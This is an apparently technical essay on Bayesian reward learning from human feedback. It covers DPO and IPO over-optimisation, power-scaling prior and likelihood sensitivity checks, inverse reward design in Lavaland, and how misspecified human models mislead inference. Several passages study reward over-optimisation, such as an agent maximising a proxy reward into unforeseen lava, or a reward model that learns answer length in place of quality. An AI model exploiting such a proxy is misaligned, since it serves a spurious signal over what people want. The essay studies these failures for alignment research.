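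In 2023, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out that the penalty fails when one response always wins. The Bradley–Terry model can explain a certain win only with an infinite reward gap, so the best-fitting language model gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large the coefficient is. Preference data sets often meet this condition because they have only one judgement per pair. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this result for the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model can adjust each response's probability separately. They also showed that the optimum can move nearly all the probability onto responses that never appeared in the training data, leaving almost none for the winners.

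DPO maximises a likelihood with no prior on the size of the rewards, like the third case with a completely flat prior. Power-scaling that likelihood would not move the optimum, because there is no prior to weigh it against.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) explains that its loss is smallest when the gap between the two log-probability ratios is exactly one over twice the coefficient, and grows if the gap gets wider. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. But if each pair has only one judgement, IPO's target gap is the same whether the winner was slightly or much better. IPO prevents runaway rewards by having the designer choose the strength of every preference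 in advance.

Fisch and colleagues returned to an explicit reward model, which a designer can regularise in the usual ways, and trained the language model to match its reward differences. A more cautious version uses a family of reward models and optimises for the worst case among them. These methods did about as well as earlier ones on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions another proposal, which replaces the usual penalty with one based on the χ² divergence and is provably robust to over-optimisation. None of these methods recovers information about preference strength that the answers don't contain.

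### Copied answers

Scaling the likelihood is like collecting more or fewer answers, and Kallioinen and colleagues specify that the observations must be conditionally independent. For comparisons, this means a mistake on one question doesn't make a mistake on another more likely once θ is known. APReL multiplies the probabilities of separate answers, which relies on the same assumption.

Real labels can easily violate this assumption. Annotators may copy each other, a data pipeline may duplicate records, and a person who misreads an instruction will make the same mistake on every question it affects. Suppose a person picks A in seven of ten questions, and a software fault then records each answer ten times. The data set contains 70 choices of A out of 100, as in the first case.

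| | Ten real answers | Each recorded ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, standard deviation | 0.61, 0.56 | 0.82, 0.21 |
| Probability that θ is negative | 14% | less than 0.01% |
| Prior sensitivity | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood sensitivity | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Diagnosis | Possible conflict | Data dominate |

With the ten real answers, the check correctly shows that the prior still matters. Duplicating the data removes this warning, so the prior seems to hardly matter. The posterior draws don't reveal the fault, because the likelihood in the software already includes the copies.

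If the designer knows about the copying, power-scaling can undo it. Setting α = 0.1 on the likelihood of the duplicated data gives exactly the posterior for ten answers. Survey statisticians use a similar correction for partial dependence. If answers come in groups of m, and any two in the same group have correlation ρ, then n answers are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. A hundred answers, ten from each of ten people, with a correlation of 0.2 within each person, are worth about 36, so α = 0.36 is a reasonable approximation. Both values of α are far from 1, so the designer should refit the model instead of reweighting the draws.

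Repeated questions pose a different problem from copied answers. Bıyık and colleagues warn that asking a batch of nearly identical questions is wasteful, because most become redundant after the first answer. But if a person's mistakes are independent each time, the repeated answers are valid evidence, and the proportion favouring A indicates how strong the preference is.

### Scaling part of the feedback

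When the answers are conditionally independent, the log likelihood is a sum with one term per answer. A designer can group the terms by annotator, date or type of question, then raise one group's likelihood to the power α and leave the rest unchanged. The slope formula for the mean still applies, with that group's log likelihood in place of the whole one. The groups' slopes add up to the slope for the whole likelihood because covariances add. Kallioinen and colleagues suggested this selective scaling in 2023 to study the influence of particular observations. The software now supports it through the "likelihood_selection" option, which *powerscale-sensitivity* documents, but the model has to store each group's log likelihood separately.

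In a variant of the first case, A is still chosen 70 times out of 100, but two annotators give 50 answers each. Ann chooses A 45 times and Ben chooses it 25 times.

| Part of the likelihood scaled | Change in the posterior mean per doubling |
|---|---|
| Ann's answers | +0.32 |
| Ben's answers | −0.30 |
| All the answers | +0.02 |

Scaling all the answers together barely changes the posterior mean, and the overall diagnosis is that the data dominate. Scaling each annotator's answers separately reveals a large disagreement. Ann's answers alone suggest a θ of 2.2 and Ben's suggest 0, so the posterior mean of 0.82 doesn't describe either annotator. The slopes show that the result depends on how many questions each annotator happened to answer, but they can't show which annotator is right or whether the two have different values.

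Designers sometimes already scale part of the feedback when tuning a model. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) lets people say that two options are equally good and multiplies the loss for those answers by an adjustable number, which amounts to power-scaling them. This number can matter a great deal when the other answers are unanimous. Suppose a person chooses A ten times and calls one pair equal, and the model counts a tie as half a vote for each side. The best-fitting θ is log(10.5/0.5), or 3.04. Doubling the weight of the tie lowers θ to 2.40, and halving it raises θ to 3.71. Scaling all eleven answers together would leave θ at 3.04, so only scaling some answers and not others shows that the strength of the preference depends on one answer.

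Grouping by type of feedback works the same way. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions. It converts demonstrations into comparisons by pairing each one with random behaviour, and it pairs each correction with the behaviour it improves on. The demonstration or correction is always recorded as the winner, so both kinds of feedback are unanimous by construction. In a Bayesian model that combined them with ratings, a designer could scale each kind separately to see which ones the inferred size of a weight depends on.

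## What does the test show when the feedback is a reward function someone wrote?

Engineers often give a machine its objective directly, by writing a reward function. The machine could take that function literally. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as feedback instead, because a designer usually writes it with particular situations in mind and can't foresee all the others. This is an awkward case for power-scaling. The data set contains a single item, and that item may have no bearing on a weight that later determines what the machine does. (The applications of power-scaling in this section, with their numbers, are original calculations.)

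### The designer's problem

In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought about. Whatever her reward function implies about lava is therefore an accident, and a robot that maximises the function may drive into it.

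Alice has a true reward function, which she knows only implicitly. She also has a training environment in mind, a set of reward functions she could write, and an idea of how the robot would behave under each. She picks the one that makes the robot behave well in the training environment, judged by her true reward. Inverse reward design infers the true reward from this proxy.

The inference rests on the assumption that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the closer it comes to producing truly good behaviour in the training environment. The proxy is therefore evidence only about behaviour there. If two proxies make the robot take the same route in training, the inference treats them as the same observation, even if one gives lava a weight of −10 and the other +10.

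Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that the proxy θ̃ produces in training, and let φ(θ′) be the same thing for any other proxy θ′ that Alice could have written. The posterior is then

p(θ | θ̃) ∝ p(θ) × exp(β θ · φ̃) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β θ · φ(θ′)) dθ′

This is the usual noisy-choice model, with proxies as the options. The numerator is larger for a candidate θ under which the proxy's behaviour scores highly. Z(θ) sums the numerator over every possible proxy, which corrects for candidates under which all behaviour scores highly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a feature everywhere in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged. A feature can be informative only if it varies between the behaviours Alice could have caused.

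Computing Z(θ) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. The first draws a finite sample of proxies, solves the planning problem for each, and adds up the results. The sum also includes the behaviour that is best under the candidate θ itself, which they found helpful in practice. The second integrates over the robot's possible behaviours instead of over proxies. This is the maximum-entropy formula, in which β acts as the number of imagined demonstrations.

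### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

The researchers tested four conditions. In the first, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava, but the training map contained no lava. In the second, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In both, the researchers picked the proxy at random.

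The other two conditions had no lava feature. Each type of terrain produced its own distribution of 50-dimensional observations, and the proxy reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to the raw observations, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to recognise those terrains and applied the reward weights to its output.

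The robot that used inverse reward design planned cautiously by judging plans under the worst reward functions in a sample from its posterior. It avoided lava in the first condition and entered it less often than the literal robot in the second. The results for raw observations were similar. The classifier condition was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target and the inference had to work from the classifier's labels.

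In the first condition, the robot's behaviour clearly depends on the prior. Alice's proxy gave the robot no evidence that lava is bad. The robot avoided lava because its prior allowed for that possibility and its planner guarded against it. If the prior had allowed only positive lava weights, the robot would have had no reason to avoid lava, even with the same proxy and planner.

### What the test reports about lava

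The training map has no lava, so the lava feature is zero for every route. The lava weight therefore drops out of θ · φ̃. It also drops out of Z(θ), because no proxy could have sent the robot across lava, so the likelihood is flat in the lava weight. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) lists as a limitation that the method can't infer the weight of a feature absent from training.

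The lava has to be missing from the whole map, not just from the route Alice's robot took. If the map had contained lava that the robot went around, some proxies would have sent the robot through it. Alice's decision not to write one of those proxies would then be evidence about the lava weight.

Suppose the grass and lava weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. Scaling the likelihood doesn't change it, while doubling α on the prior narrows it by 29 per cent. The prior sensitivity is about 0.08. The test's diagnosis of a weak likelihood is correct.

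Now suppose both priors are uniform between fixed limits. Scaling the likelihood still does nothing, and neither does scaling a uniform prior. Both sensitivities are zero, so there is no warning, even though the lava weight comes entirely from the prior.

Kallioinen and colleagues expect a posterior that responds to neither kind of scaling to cause trouble during fitting. That is reasonable for a flat prior without limits, where the sampler would drift towards infinity. If the prior has limits, the sampler moves freely between them and returns a uniform distribution for lava without any trouble.

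The paper on the Lavaland experiments gives the prior only as P(w), without specifying its form. The uniform draw in the first two conditions selected the proxy, so it isn't the prior over true rewards. In follow-up papers, Mindermann and colleagues drew candidate reward vectors with weights from −9 to 9 and gave them equal probability, and He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, also started from a uniform prior. In both cases, power-scaling the prior would give a sensitivity of zero for every weight.

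The limits of the uniform prior strongly affect how the agent treats an unseen feature. With limits of −9 and 9, the feature's posterior mean is about 0, and Mindermann and colleagues plan with the posterior mean, so their agent would be indifferent to it. With limits of −9 and 0, the mean would be −4.5 and the agent would go out of its way to avoid the feature. Neither prior triggers a warning, but the problem is easy to find by plotting the prior and posterior for lava on the same axes, which shows that they are identical.

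### When lava borrows from grass

Independent priors are a strong assumption. A designer might reasonably think that someone who dislikes one kind of terrain probably dislikes others, and so give the weights a positive correlation. Suppose the grass and lava weights still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but have a correlation of 0.8. Alice's proxy implies a grass weight of −2, with a standard error of 0.5.

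The grass weight behaves like any normal example. The feedback has a precision of 4 and the prior has a precision of 1, so the posterior mean is −1.6. The lava weight's mean is 0.8 times that, or −1.28. Doubling the exponent on the likelihood moves the grass mean to −1.78 and the lava mean to −1.42. The table compares the test's results for lava under the three priors.

| Prior on the grass and lava weights | Prior sensitivity of lava | Likelihood sensitivity of lava | Diagnosis |
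|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal | 0.08 | 0 | Weak likelihood |
| Independent uniform | 0 | 0 | No diagnosis |
| Normal, correlation 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.07 | Possible conflict |

The proxy contains no direct evidence about lava in any of the three cases. With the correlated prior, however, the likelihood sensitivity exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so Alice's reward function appears to involve lava. A reader could even conclude that Alice disagreed with the prior about lava.

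The arithmetic is right, and so is the posterior if the designer believes the grass and lava weights are correlated. Likelihood sensitivity shows that the lava weight's posterior would change if the feedback counted for more, but not that the feedback was about that weight. In this example, the feedback changes the grass weight, and the lava weight changes with it because the prior correlates the two.

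Power-scaling can't test the assumption that does this. Raising a normal prior to a power multiplies all its variances and covariances by the same number, so the correlation stays at 0.8 for every α. To see how much depends on it, the designer has to vary the correlation directly:

| Prior correlation | Posterior mean of lava | Standard deviation | Probability that the lava weight is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
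| 0.8 | −1.28 | 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.4 | −0.64 | 0.93 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| −0.8 | 1.28 | 0.70 | 97% |

Alice wrote the same reward function in every row, so the prior's correlation matrix is the first thing to inspect. If a weight has high likelihood sensitivity but its feature never varied in training, the correlations will show where the sensitivity came from.

A second calculation removes the borrowed part by subtracting 0.8 times the grass weight from the lava weight. The remainder is independent of the grass weight, and its prior and posterior are the same normal distribution, with standard deviation 0.6. The test gives this remainder a likelihood sensitivity of zero, which is the result one would want for lava. Even if Alice's feedback were counted an unlimited number of times, the mean of the lava weight would only reach −1.6, and its standard deviation would never fall below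 0.6.

Weights can depend on each other in ways that a correlation matrix doesn't show. The uniform prior over a ball, which is common in work on comparisons, gives the weights no linear correlation but makes them dependent by limiting the length of the weight vector. With only grass and lava weights, the lava weight starts with a standard deviation of 0.50. If the feedback fixed the grass weight at −0.9, the standard deviation of the lava weight would fall to 0.25. Scaling the likelihood would then affect the lava weight, while scaling the prior would not. If the effect were large enough to cross the threshold, the diagnosis would be that the data dominate.

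Correlated priors are still useful because they let a learner generalise from what a person has said to what they haven't. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, show how much information a proxy can need without them. They study a very capable agent that maximises a proxy fixed in advance, and they assume that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under their conditions, a safe proxy needs more information as any particular outcome becomes harder to attain. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. They acknowledge that independence rules out learning about one outcome from another, and they treat only an extreme form of generalisation, in which outcomes fall into groups with identical rewards. A designer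 who wants to infer Alice's views on lava from her views on grass has to put that link in the prior and should be able to defend it.

### Two sensors that always agree

Lavaland's second condition has a related problem. Suppose each sensor has its own weight for "this looks like the target". The sensors agree everywhere in training, so the likelihood depends only on the sum of the two weights. Suppose also that the weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the proxy implies a sum of 2 with a standard error of 0.5.

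| Quantity | Prior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Either weight alone | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Difference between the weights | 0.08 | 0 |

Checking the weights one at a time gives both the "weak likelihood" diagnosis, which hides that the feedback was quite informative about their sum. The difference between the weights comes entirely from the prior, and it matters when the sensors disagree, as they do over lava.

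Kallioinen and colleagues recommend a whitening transformation for such cases. It replaces the parameters with uncorrelated combinations of them, such as principal components, and the check then runs on those. Here the combinations would be the sum and the difference. Combinations of many weights are hard to interpret, so Kallioinen and colleagues suggest checking the quantities one cares about instead. For a robot, natural choices are the reward of a particular cell and the difference in reward between two plans. This also works in the conditions without a lava feature, because each posterior draw still assigns a reward to a lava cell even though there is no lava weight to check.

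### What it means to scale one reward function

With a hundred comparisons, setting α = 1.1 on the likelihood is roughly like having ten more answers. If the feedback is one written reward function, setting α = 2 is like having a second designer who wants the same things, makes independent mistakes, and writes a proxy that leads to the same behaviour in training. Setting α = 0.5 has no such interpretation, because a designer can't write half a reward function, but the slope at α = 1 is still well defined.

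This only makes sense if the second designer is independent. If Alice wrote both reward functions, she would probably repeat her mistakes in the second, and the two together would provide less evidence than two independent observations.

With a single observation, a designer can easily see the proxy's whole effect by plotting a weight at several values of α from 0, where the posterior is just the prior, to 1. The mean lava weight under the correlated prior goes from 0 at α = 0 to −1.07 at α = 0.5 and −1.28 at α = 1, while under the independent priors it does not change.

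Some designers write more than one reward function. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) asked people to write a separate proxy for each training environment, instead of one that worked in all of them. The method assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward, so the likelihood is a product with one factor per environment. In studies with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm, writing separate proxies took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing a single one. In new environments, the gap between the reward earned and the best possible reward was 69.8 per cent smaller. The method worked best when each environment contained some of the relevant features but not all of them. The participants were matching a route they had been shown, so the studies didn't test whether people can work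 out what they want.

Separate proxies suit power-scaling because a designer can scale one environment's likelihood factor at a time. Suppose only one environment contains lava. If scaling another environment's factor changes the inferred weight on lava, the effect must be indirect. Either the prior links lava to something in that other environment, or the proxy for the lava environment showed only a trade-off between lava and another feature.

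It is less obvious how to count a single proxy written for several environments. For comparison with their own method, Ratner and colleagues act as if the designer had chosen the proxy separately in each environment, and multiply the normalised probabilities. He and Dragan instead add up the rewards from all the environments inside one exponential and normalise once. If an engineer listed the same map twice by accident, the first formula would square the likelihood, which is the same as setting α = 2. The second would double β, which has a different effect on the posterior.

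He and Dragan's method also asks the designer to revise the proxy as new environments are added. In one version, each revised proxy has to work in all the environments so far, and the update treats it as independent of the earlier ones. After five rounds, the first environment has contributed to five likelihoods. If the designer changed only one weight each time, those likelihoods mostly count the same judgement repeatedly, and the test would understate the prior's influence, as it does with copied answers. Their other version avoids this repeated counting because each proxy covers only the new environment.

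### Errors in the normalising constant

Only constants that are the same for every draw cancel from the importance weights. Z(θ) differs from one candidate reward function to the next, so it stays in the weights for the likelihood:

weight = [exp(β θ · φ̃) / Z(θ)]^(α−1)

If the software uses an estimate of Z(θ) whose logarithm is off by ε(θ), the slope of a weight's posterior mean is off by −ln 2 × Cov(ε(θ), θ). The error therefore affects the slope only to the extent that it covaries with the weight.

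An error that is the same for all candidates has zero covariance, so it has no effect. For example, Ratner and colleagues average over their sampled proxies while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sum them, but the weights are the same either way. Independent noise also has little effect. If the software draws new proxies for every candidate and the error in log Z has a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope from 4,000 posterior draws will typically be off by about 0.005 posterior standard deviations.

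An error is dangerous when it varies systematically with θ, which can happen when all the candidates share one small sample of proxies. Suppose the training map has two routes, one over dirt and one over grass, and one in ten of the proxies Alice could write would send the robot over the grass. Her proxy produces the dirt route. One candidate reward function gives the dirt route a reward 3 higher than the grass route, and another does the reverse. With β = 1 and the exact Z, Alice's proxy is 3.2 times as likely under the first candidate as under the second.

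If we estimate Z from ten random proxies, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them takes the grass route. The estimated likelihood is then identical for both candidates, so the test shows a weak likelihood even though the feedback was informative. If three of the ten took the grass route, the factor would be 9.4, and the feedback would look stronger than it is.

Adding the candidate's own best behaviour to the sum improves the estimate considerably. For the candidate that prefers grass, this restores the missing grass route, and the factor becomes 2.7 even when the sample contains no grass proxies. This is probably why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding the best behaviour improved their results.

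The usual safeguards don't detect a bad sample of proxies. At α = 1.01 the importance weights are nearly equal whether or not Z is right, so the Pareto k doesn't reveal an error in Z. Scaling the prior doesn't involve Z directly, but it uses draws from a posterior that already contains the error. Repeating the whole inference with a different sample of proxies would show whether the sensitivities change. This requires solving more planning problems, so the check would no longer be computationally trivial.

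Errors can also build up over several rounds. He and Dragan represent the posterior by a set of candidate rewards. After each new proxy, they reweight the candidates using a sampled estimate of the normaliser, and then resample. A poor estimate in an early round can eliminate good candidates, and later reweighting cannot restore them. Mindermann and colleagues avoid the problem by having the designer choose from a short list of reward functions, so the normaliser is a sum over that list, which the software can compute directly.

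The result for lava still holds when the candidates share the same sample of proxies. The map has no lava, so none of the sampled proxies can send the robot across it. The estimated Z(θ) therefore doesn't depend on the lava weight, however inaccurate the estimate is in other respects.

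## Does the test notice when the model of the human is wrong?

Often it doesn't. The likelihood contains the model of the human, so power-scaling treats that model as correct. If the model is wrong, more feedback still makes the posterior narrower, but around whichever reward function best imitates the answers. The prior's influence fades just as it would with good feedback, and the diagnosis is that the data dominate. (This explanation and the worked examples below are original.)

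### Answer length mistaken for quality

Suppose raters compare pairs of chatbot answers. The reward model has one feature, a quality score, and in every pair one answer scores one unit higher than the other. The raters ignore quality and usually pick the longer answer.

| Pairs | Number | Longer answer chosen | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 75 | 68 | 68 |
| Longer answer is worse | 25 | 23 | 2 |
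| All | 100 | 91 | 70 |

The model has no length feature, so its only data are that the better answer won 70 times out of 100. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the inference is the same as in the first comparison example, so the weight on quality has a posterior mean of 0.82 and the data dominate. A hundred times as many comparisons in the same proportions would cut the posterior standard deviation from 0.21 to about 0.02 and make the result look even safer.

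If we add length as a second feature, the best-fitting weight on quality falls to −0.08, with a standard error of 0.42, and the weight on length is 2.36. The original model predicts that raters will choose a better but shorter answer 69 per cent of the time, but they chose it in 2 pairs out of 25. These choices can't show whether the raters want long answers or are just swayed by length.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same problem in general form, treating a learned reward as a mixture of what people truly find acceptable and a spurious feature that happens to be associated with preferred outputs in the data. If the relation between the two changes after training, optimising the reward can favour outputs with a lot of the spurious feature and little real merit. In one example, training on the reward lowers the true acceptance rate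 even though the reward had looked predictive.

### Wrong options and wrong kinds of mistake

Early work on these errors relied on simulations. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

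The experiments covered several kinds of mismatch on four grid maps with lava, using a uniform prior and 24 trials of each kind. The robot tended to be overconfident when it assumed the person had too few options and underconfident when it assumed too many. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch. Losses were worst when the person lacked the best option and the robot's list of options only partly overlapped with theirs, averaging 2.06 units of reward and reaching 24.7. The average was 0.23 when the person lacked the best option but the robot's list included everything they could do.

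The large losses occurred because the person's choice could be the best of the options they had but the worst of those the robot thought they had. Suppose the weight on each square of lava is either −1 or +1, and β is 1. A person chooses a route with five squares of lava over one with six. If the robot knows both routes, this choice favours −1 by a factor of 2.7, but if it thinks the alternative had no lava, the same choice favours +1 by a factor of 148.

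An informative prior can reveal this mistake, but only while the robot has seen few demonstrations. If the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that the person dislikes lava, one such demonstration lowers that to 6 per cent. Scaling the prior then changes the probability by 0.08 per doubling and scaling the likelihood changes it by 0.19, which suggests a conflict between the prior and the likelihood. After a second identical demonstration, the probability is 0.04 per cent and neither scaling has a noticeable effect.

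In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness or an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They measured how much probability the inference gave to the true reward function. Treating these people as noisily rational could give worse results than keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see the larger one further off, and the robot concludes that the small reward is nearly as good.

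This undermines the usual reading of the test, which treats low prior sensitivity as a good sign. If the posterior is worse than the prior, a more influential prior would have been better. Merker and colleagues found something similar in 2026. Much of their prior's advantage in simulation seems to come from removing misleading evidence about the features that the demonstrations neglected.

Chan and colleagues also found that knowing the type of bias was often enough to beat the noisy-rationality model, even when the assumed strength of the bias was wrong. A correctly modelled bias could also make people's behaviour more informative about their reward function. In a driving simulation, short-sighted drivers behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, whereas drivers who planned far ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their reward function, so their behaviour revealed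 almost nothing about it.

### Does a small error in the model do small harm?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) gave two answers in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The discouraging one applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any data set, they could construct a human who behaves almost identically to the model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction is artificial, because the human differs from the model only in tiny ranges around the actions in the data.

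The more encouraging answer requires that both the human and the model satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, with a constant c. Roughly, the log likelihood must curve downwards everywhere as the reward parameters change, at a rate of at least c. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the human and the model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the human visits. Halving this average halves the limit on the error.

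Experiments on grid maps and a lunar-landing game were consistent with this. One experiment used demonstrations from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The reward error fell as Hong and colleagues moved the assumed human model towards a policy trained to imitate these people.

Power-scaling can't show whether this limit on the error is small. The constant c measures how informative a single observation is, while the test responds to the total information in all the observations. Ten thousand barely informative answers can easily dominate a prior even though c is tiny, and the formula then allows a large error. Collecting more such answers doesn't reduce the limit.

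Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, were more pessimistic. They objected that Hong and colleagues had not shown that log-concavity is common, and that two rewards can have similar parameters but rank behaviours in opposite orders. For instance, if one person's reward for A is 0.02 higher than for B and another's is 0.02 lower, they pick A 50.5 and 49.5 per cent of the time respectively, so a tiny bias could make one person look like the other.

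Skalse and Abate therefore used a distance that depends on how rewards rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and 0.5 if the rewards are nearly unrelated. They proved that a very small error in how much the person is assumed to discount the future, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce a distance of at least 0.5. These are worst cases over a very broad set of rewards, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower set might avoid some of them.

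A wrong β, by contrast, does not change the ranking in their analysis. They assume that the learner observes the person's whole policy and can rescale the reward to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does damage in a setting with a handful of answers and weights of fixed length, where neither assumption holds.

Recent papers consider other ways the model can be wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on suboptimal people assumed their policy was fixed, though a real person may still be learning the task. *MAVRL* (2026), a method that combines several types of feedback, includes tests in which the data come from far noisier people than the model assumes, with a β of 0.01 instead of 5 for comparisons. Its tests also vary how readily people stop the robot, but they don't give people values that the model leaves out.

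In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people fit the model. Most methods assume that people comparing two clips of behaviour add up the rewards in each. But people may judge how good the decisions were, and so prefer a car that drives sensibly towards a distant goal over one that collects a few coins on a detour. Training people to follow a chosen model brought their answers close to it. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, people trained on one task didn't conform to one of the models on a new task, possibly because of fatigue.

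### A robot that infers its own confidence

Bobu and colleagues developed the existing method closest to a warning about a wrong model. They infer β, which they call the robot's "situational confidence", along with θ. If no available reward function explains what the person did, the behaviour looks random, so the inferred β should be low.

The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β) and updates it after each demonstration ξ:

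new b(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

Here P(ξ | θ, β) is the usual noisy-choice probability, with the length of θ fixed at 1 so that β can be compared across reward functions. At β = 0 every θ gives the demonstration the same probability, so the posterior over θ equals its prior. A robot could raise a warning if the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ. It could also ignore the input, or plan with its full posterior, which means relying on the prior when β is low.

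Their main example is a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. It knows three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues used 19 possible weight vectors, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and a uniform prior. They approximated the normalising sum with 1,500 sampled trajectories. Three demonstrations illustrate the results:

- A computer-generated demonstration kept the cup as close to the table as possible. The posterior peaked at the correct weights and the highest β.
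- A person tried to do the same but moved less precisely. The posterior still favoured the correct weights, with a lower β and less certainty.
- A computer-generated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which wasn't among the robot's features. The posterior was spread over all the weight vectors at the lowest values of β.

Twelve people then provided demonstrations. When they avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights with high confidence. When they avoided their own bodies, confidence was low, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered it further.

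A different starting position caused a failure. Some people who were protecting their own bodies also happened to keep the cup far from the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The length example can fail in the same way. If we fix the weight on quality at +1 or −1 and use the same nine values of β, 70 choices out of 100 lead to a probability of more than 99.9 per cent for +1 and about 95 per cent for β = 1, a value that would not make anyone suspect the model.

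Bobu and colleagues also built a faster version for physical corrections, where a person pushes the robot's arm as it moves. It compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the actual push is much larger, that suggests the person was trying to change something else, so the robot learns less from it.

In a study of this version, 12 people corrected the robot in four tasks, using both the new method, which infers β, and one with β fixed. The robot either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and it knew about the relevant feature in two of the tasks. In the two where it didn't, inferring β brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the target (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less. There was no significant difference when the robot knew the feature. Participants noticed less unintended learning with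 the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge limits to the method. A rich enough set of reward functions may contain one that explains almost any single input, so detecting a gap takes many varied inputs. A low β also can't show whether a feature is missing or the noisy-choice model is wrong. The experiments covered simple movements with few features, and the version for corrections needs calibration data. Merker and colleagues have since used a separate β for each feature. A β of zero means the person ignored that feature, and the likelihood is flat in its weight.

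### Power-scaling with β inferred

If β is inferred rather than fixed, power-scaling should show the weak-likelihood pattern when no θ explains the feedback. The posterior moves towards low values of β, where the likelihood hardly depends on θ, so the posterior over θ moves back towards its prior. No published work appears to have tested this prediction.

A small grid calculation confirms this. Suppose a robot knows only one feature, speed, and the length of θ is fixed at 1, so its owner either likes speed or dislikes it. The prior probability of liking speed is 0.8. The owner answers 20 questions in which one option is one unit faster than the other. In the first case, the owner cares only about noise, which is unrelated to speed in these questions, and picks the faster option 8 times. In the second, the owner dislikes speed and picks the faster option twice. The robot either fixes β at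 3 or infers it from the nine values above, starting with equal probabilities. The slopes give the size, but not the direction, of the change in the probability of liking speed per doubling.

| | Owner cares about noise | Owner dislikes speed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster option chosen | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Probability of liking speed, β fixed at 3 | 0.00002 | almost 0 |
| Probability of liking speed, β inferred | 0.70 | 0.007 |
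| Probability that β is 0.3 or less | 96% | 2% |
| Slope when scaling the prior, β inferred | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Slope when scaling the likelihood, β inferred | 0.05 | 0.03 |

With β fixed, the robot becomes practically certain that both owners dislike speed. Both slopes are close to zero for each owner, so power-scaling gives no warning. The fixed value could even be right for this owner. At β = 3, people pick the better of two options that differ by one unit 95 per cent of the time, and this owner may be that consistent about noise.

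With β inferred, the first owner's answers lower the probability of liking speed only from 0.80 to 0.70, and the prior matters about four times as much as the likelihood. The second owner's answers still override the prior. So the test can detect a missing feature if β is free to fall, the feature is unrelated to those in the model, and the prior is informative. Bobu and colleagues used a uniform prior, so in their experiments the low β would have to be the warning.

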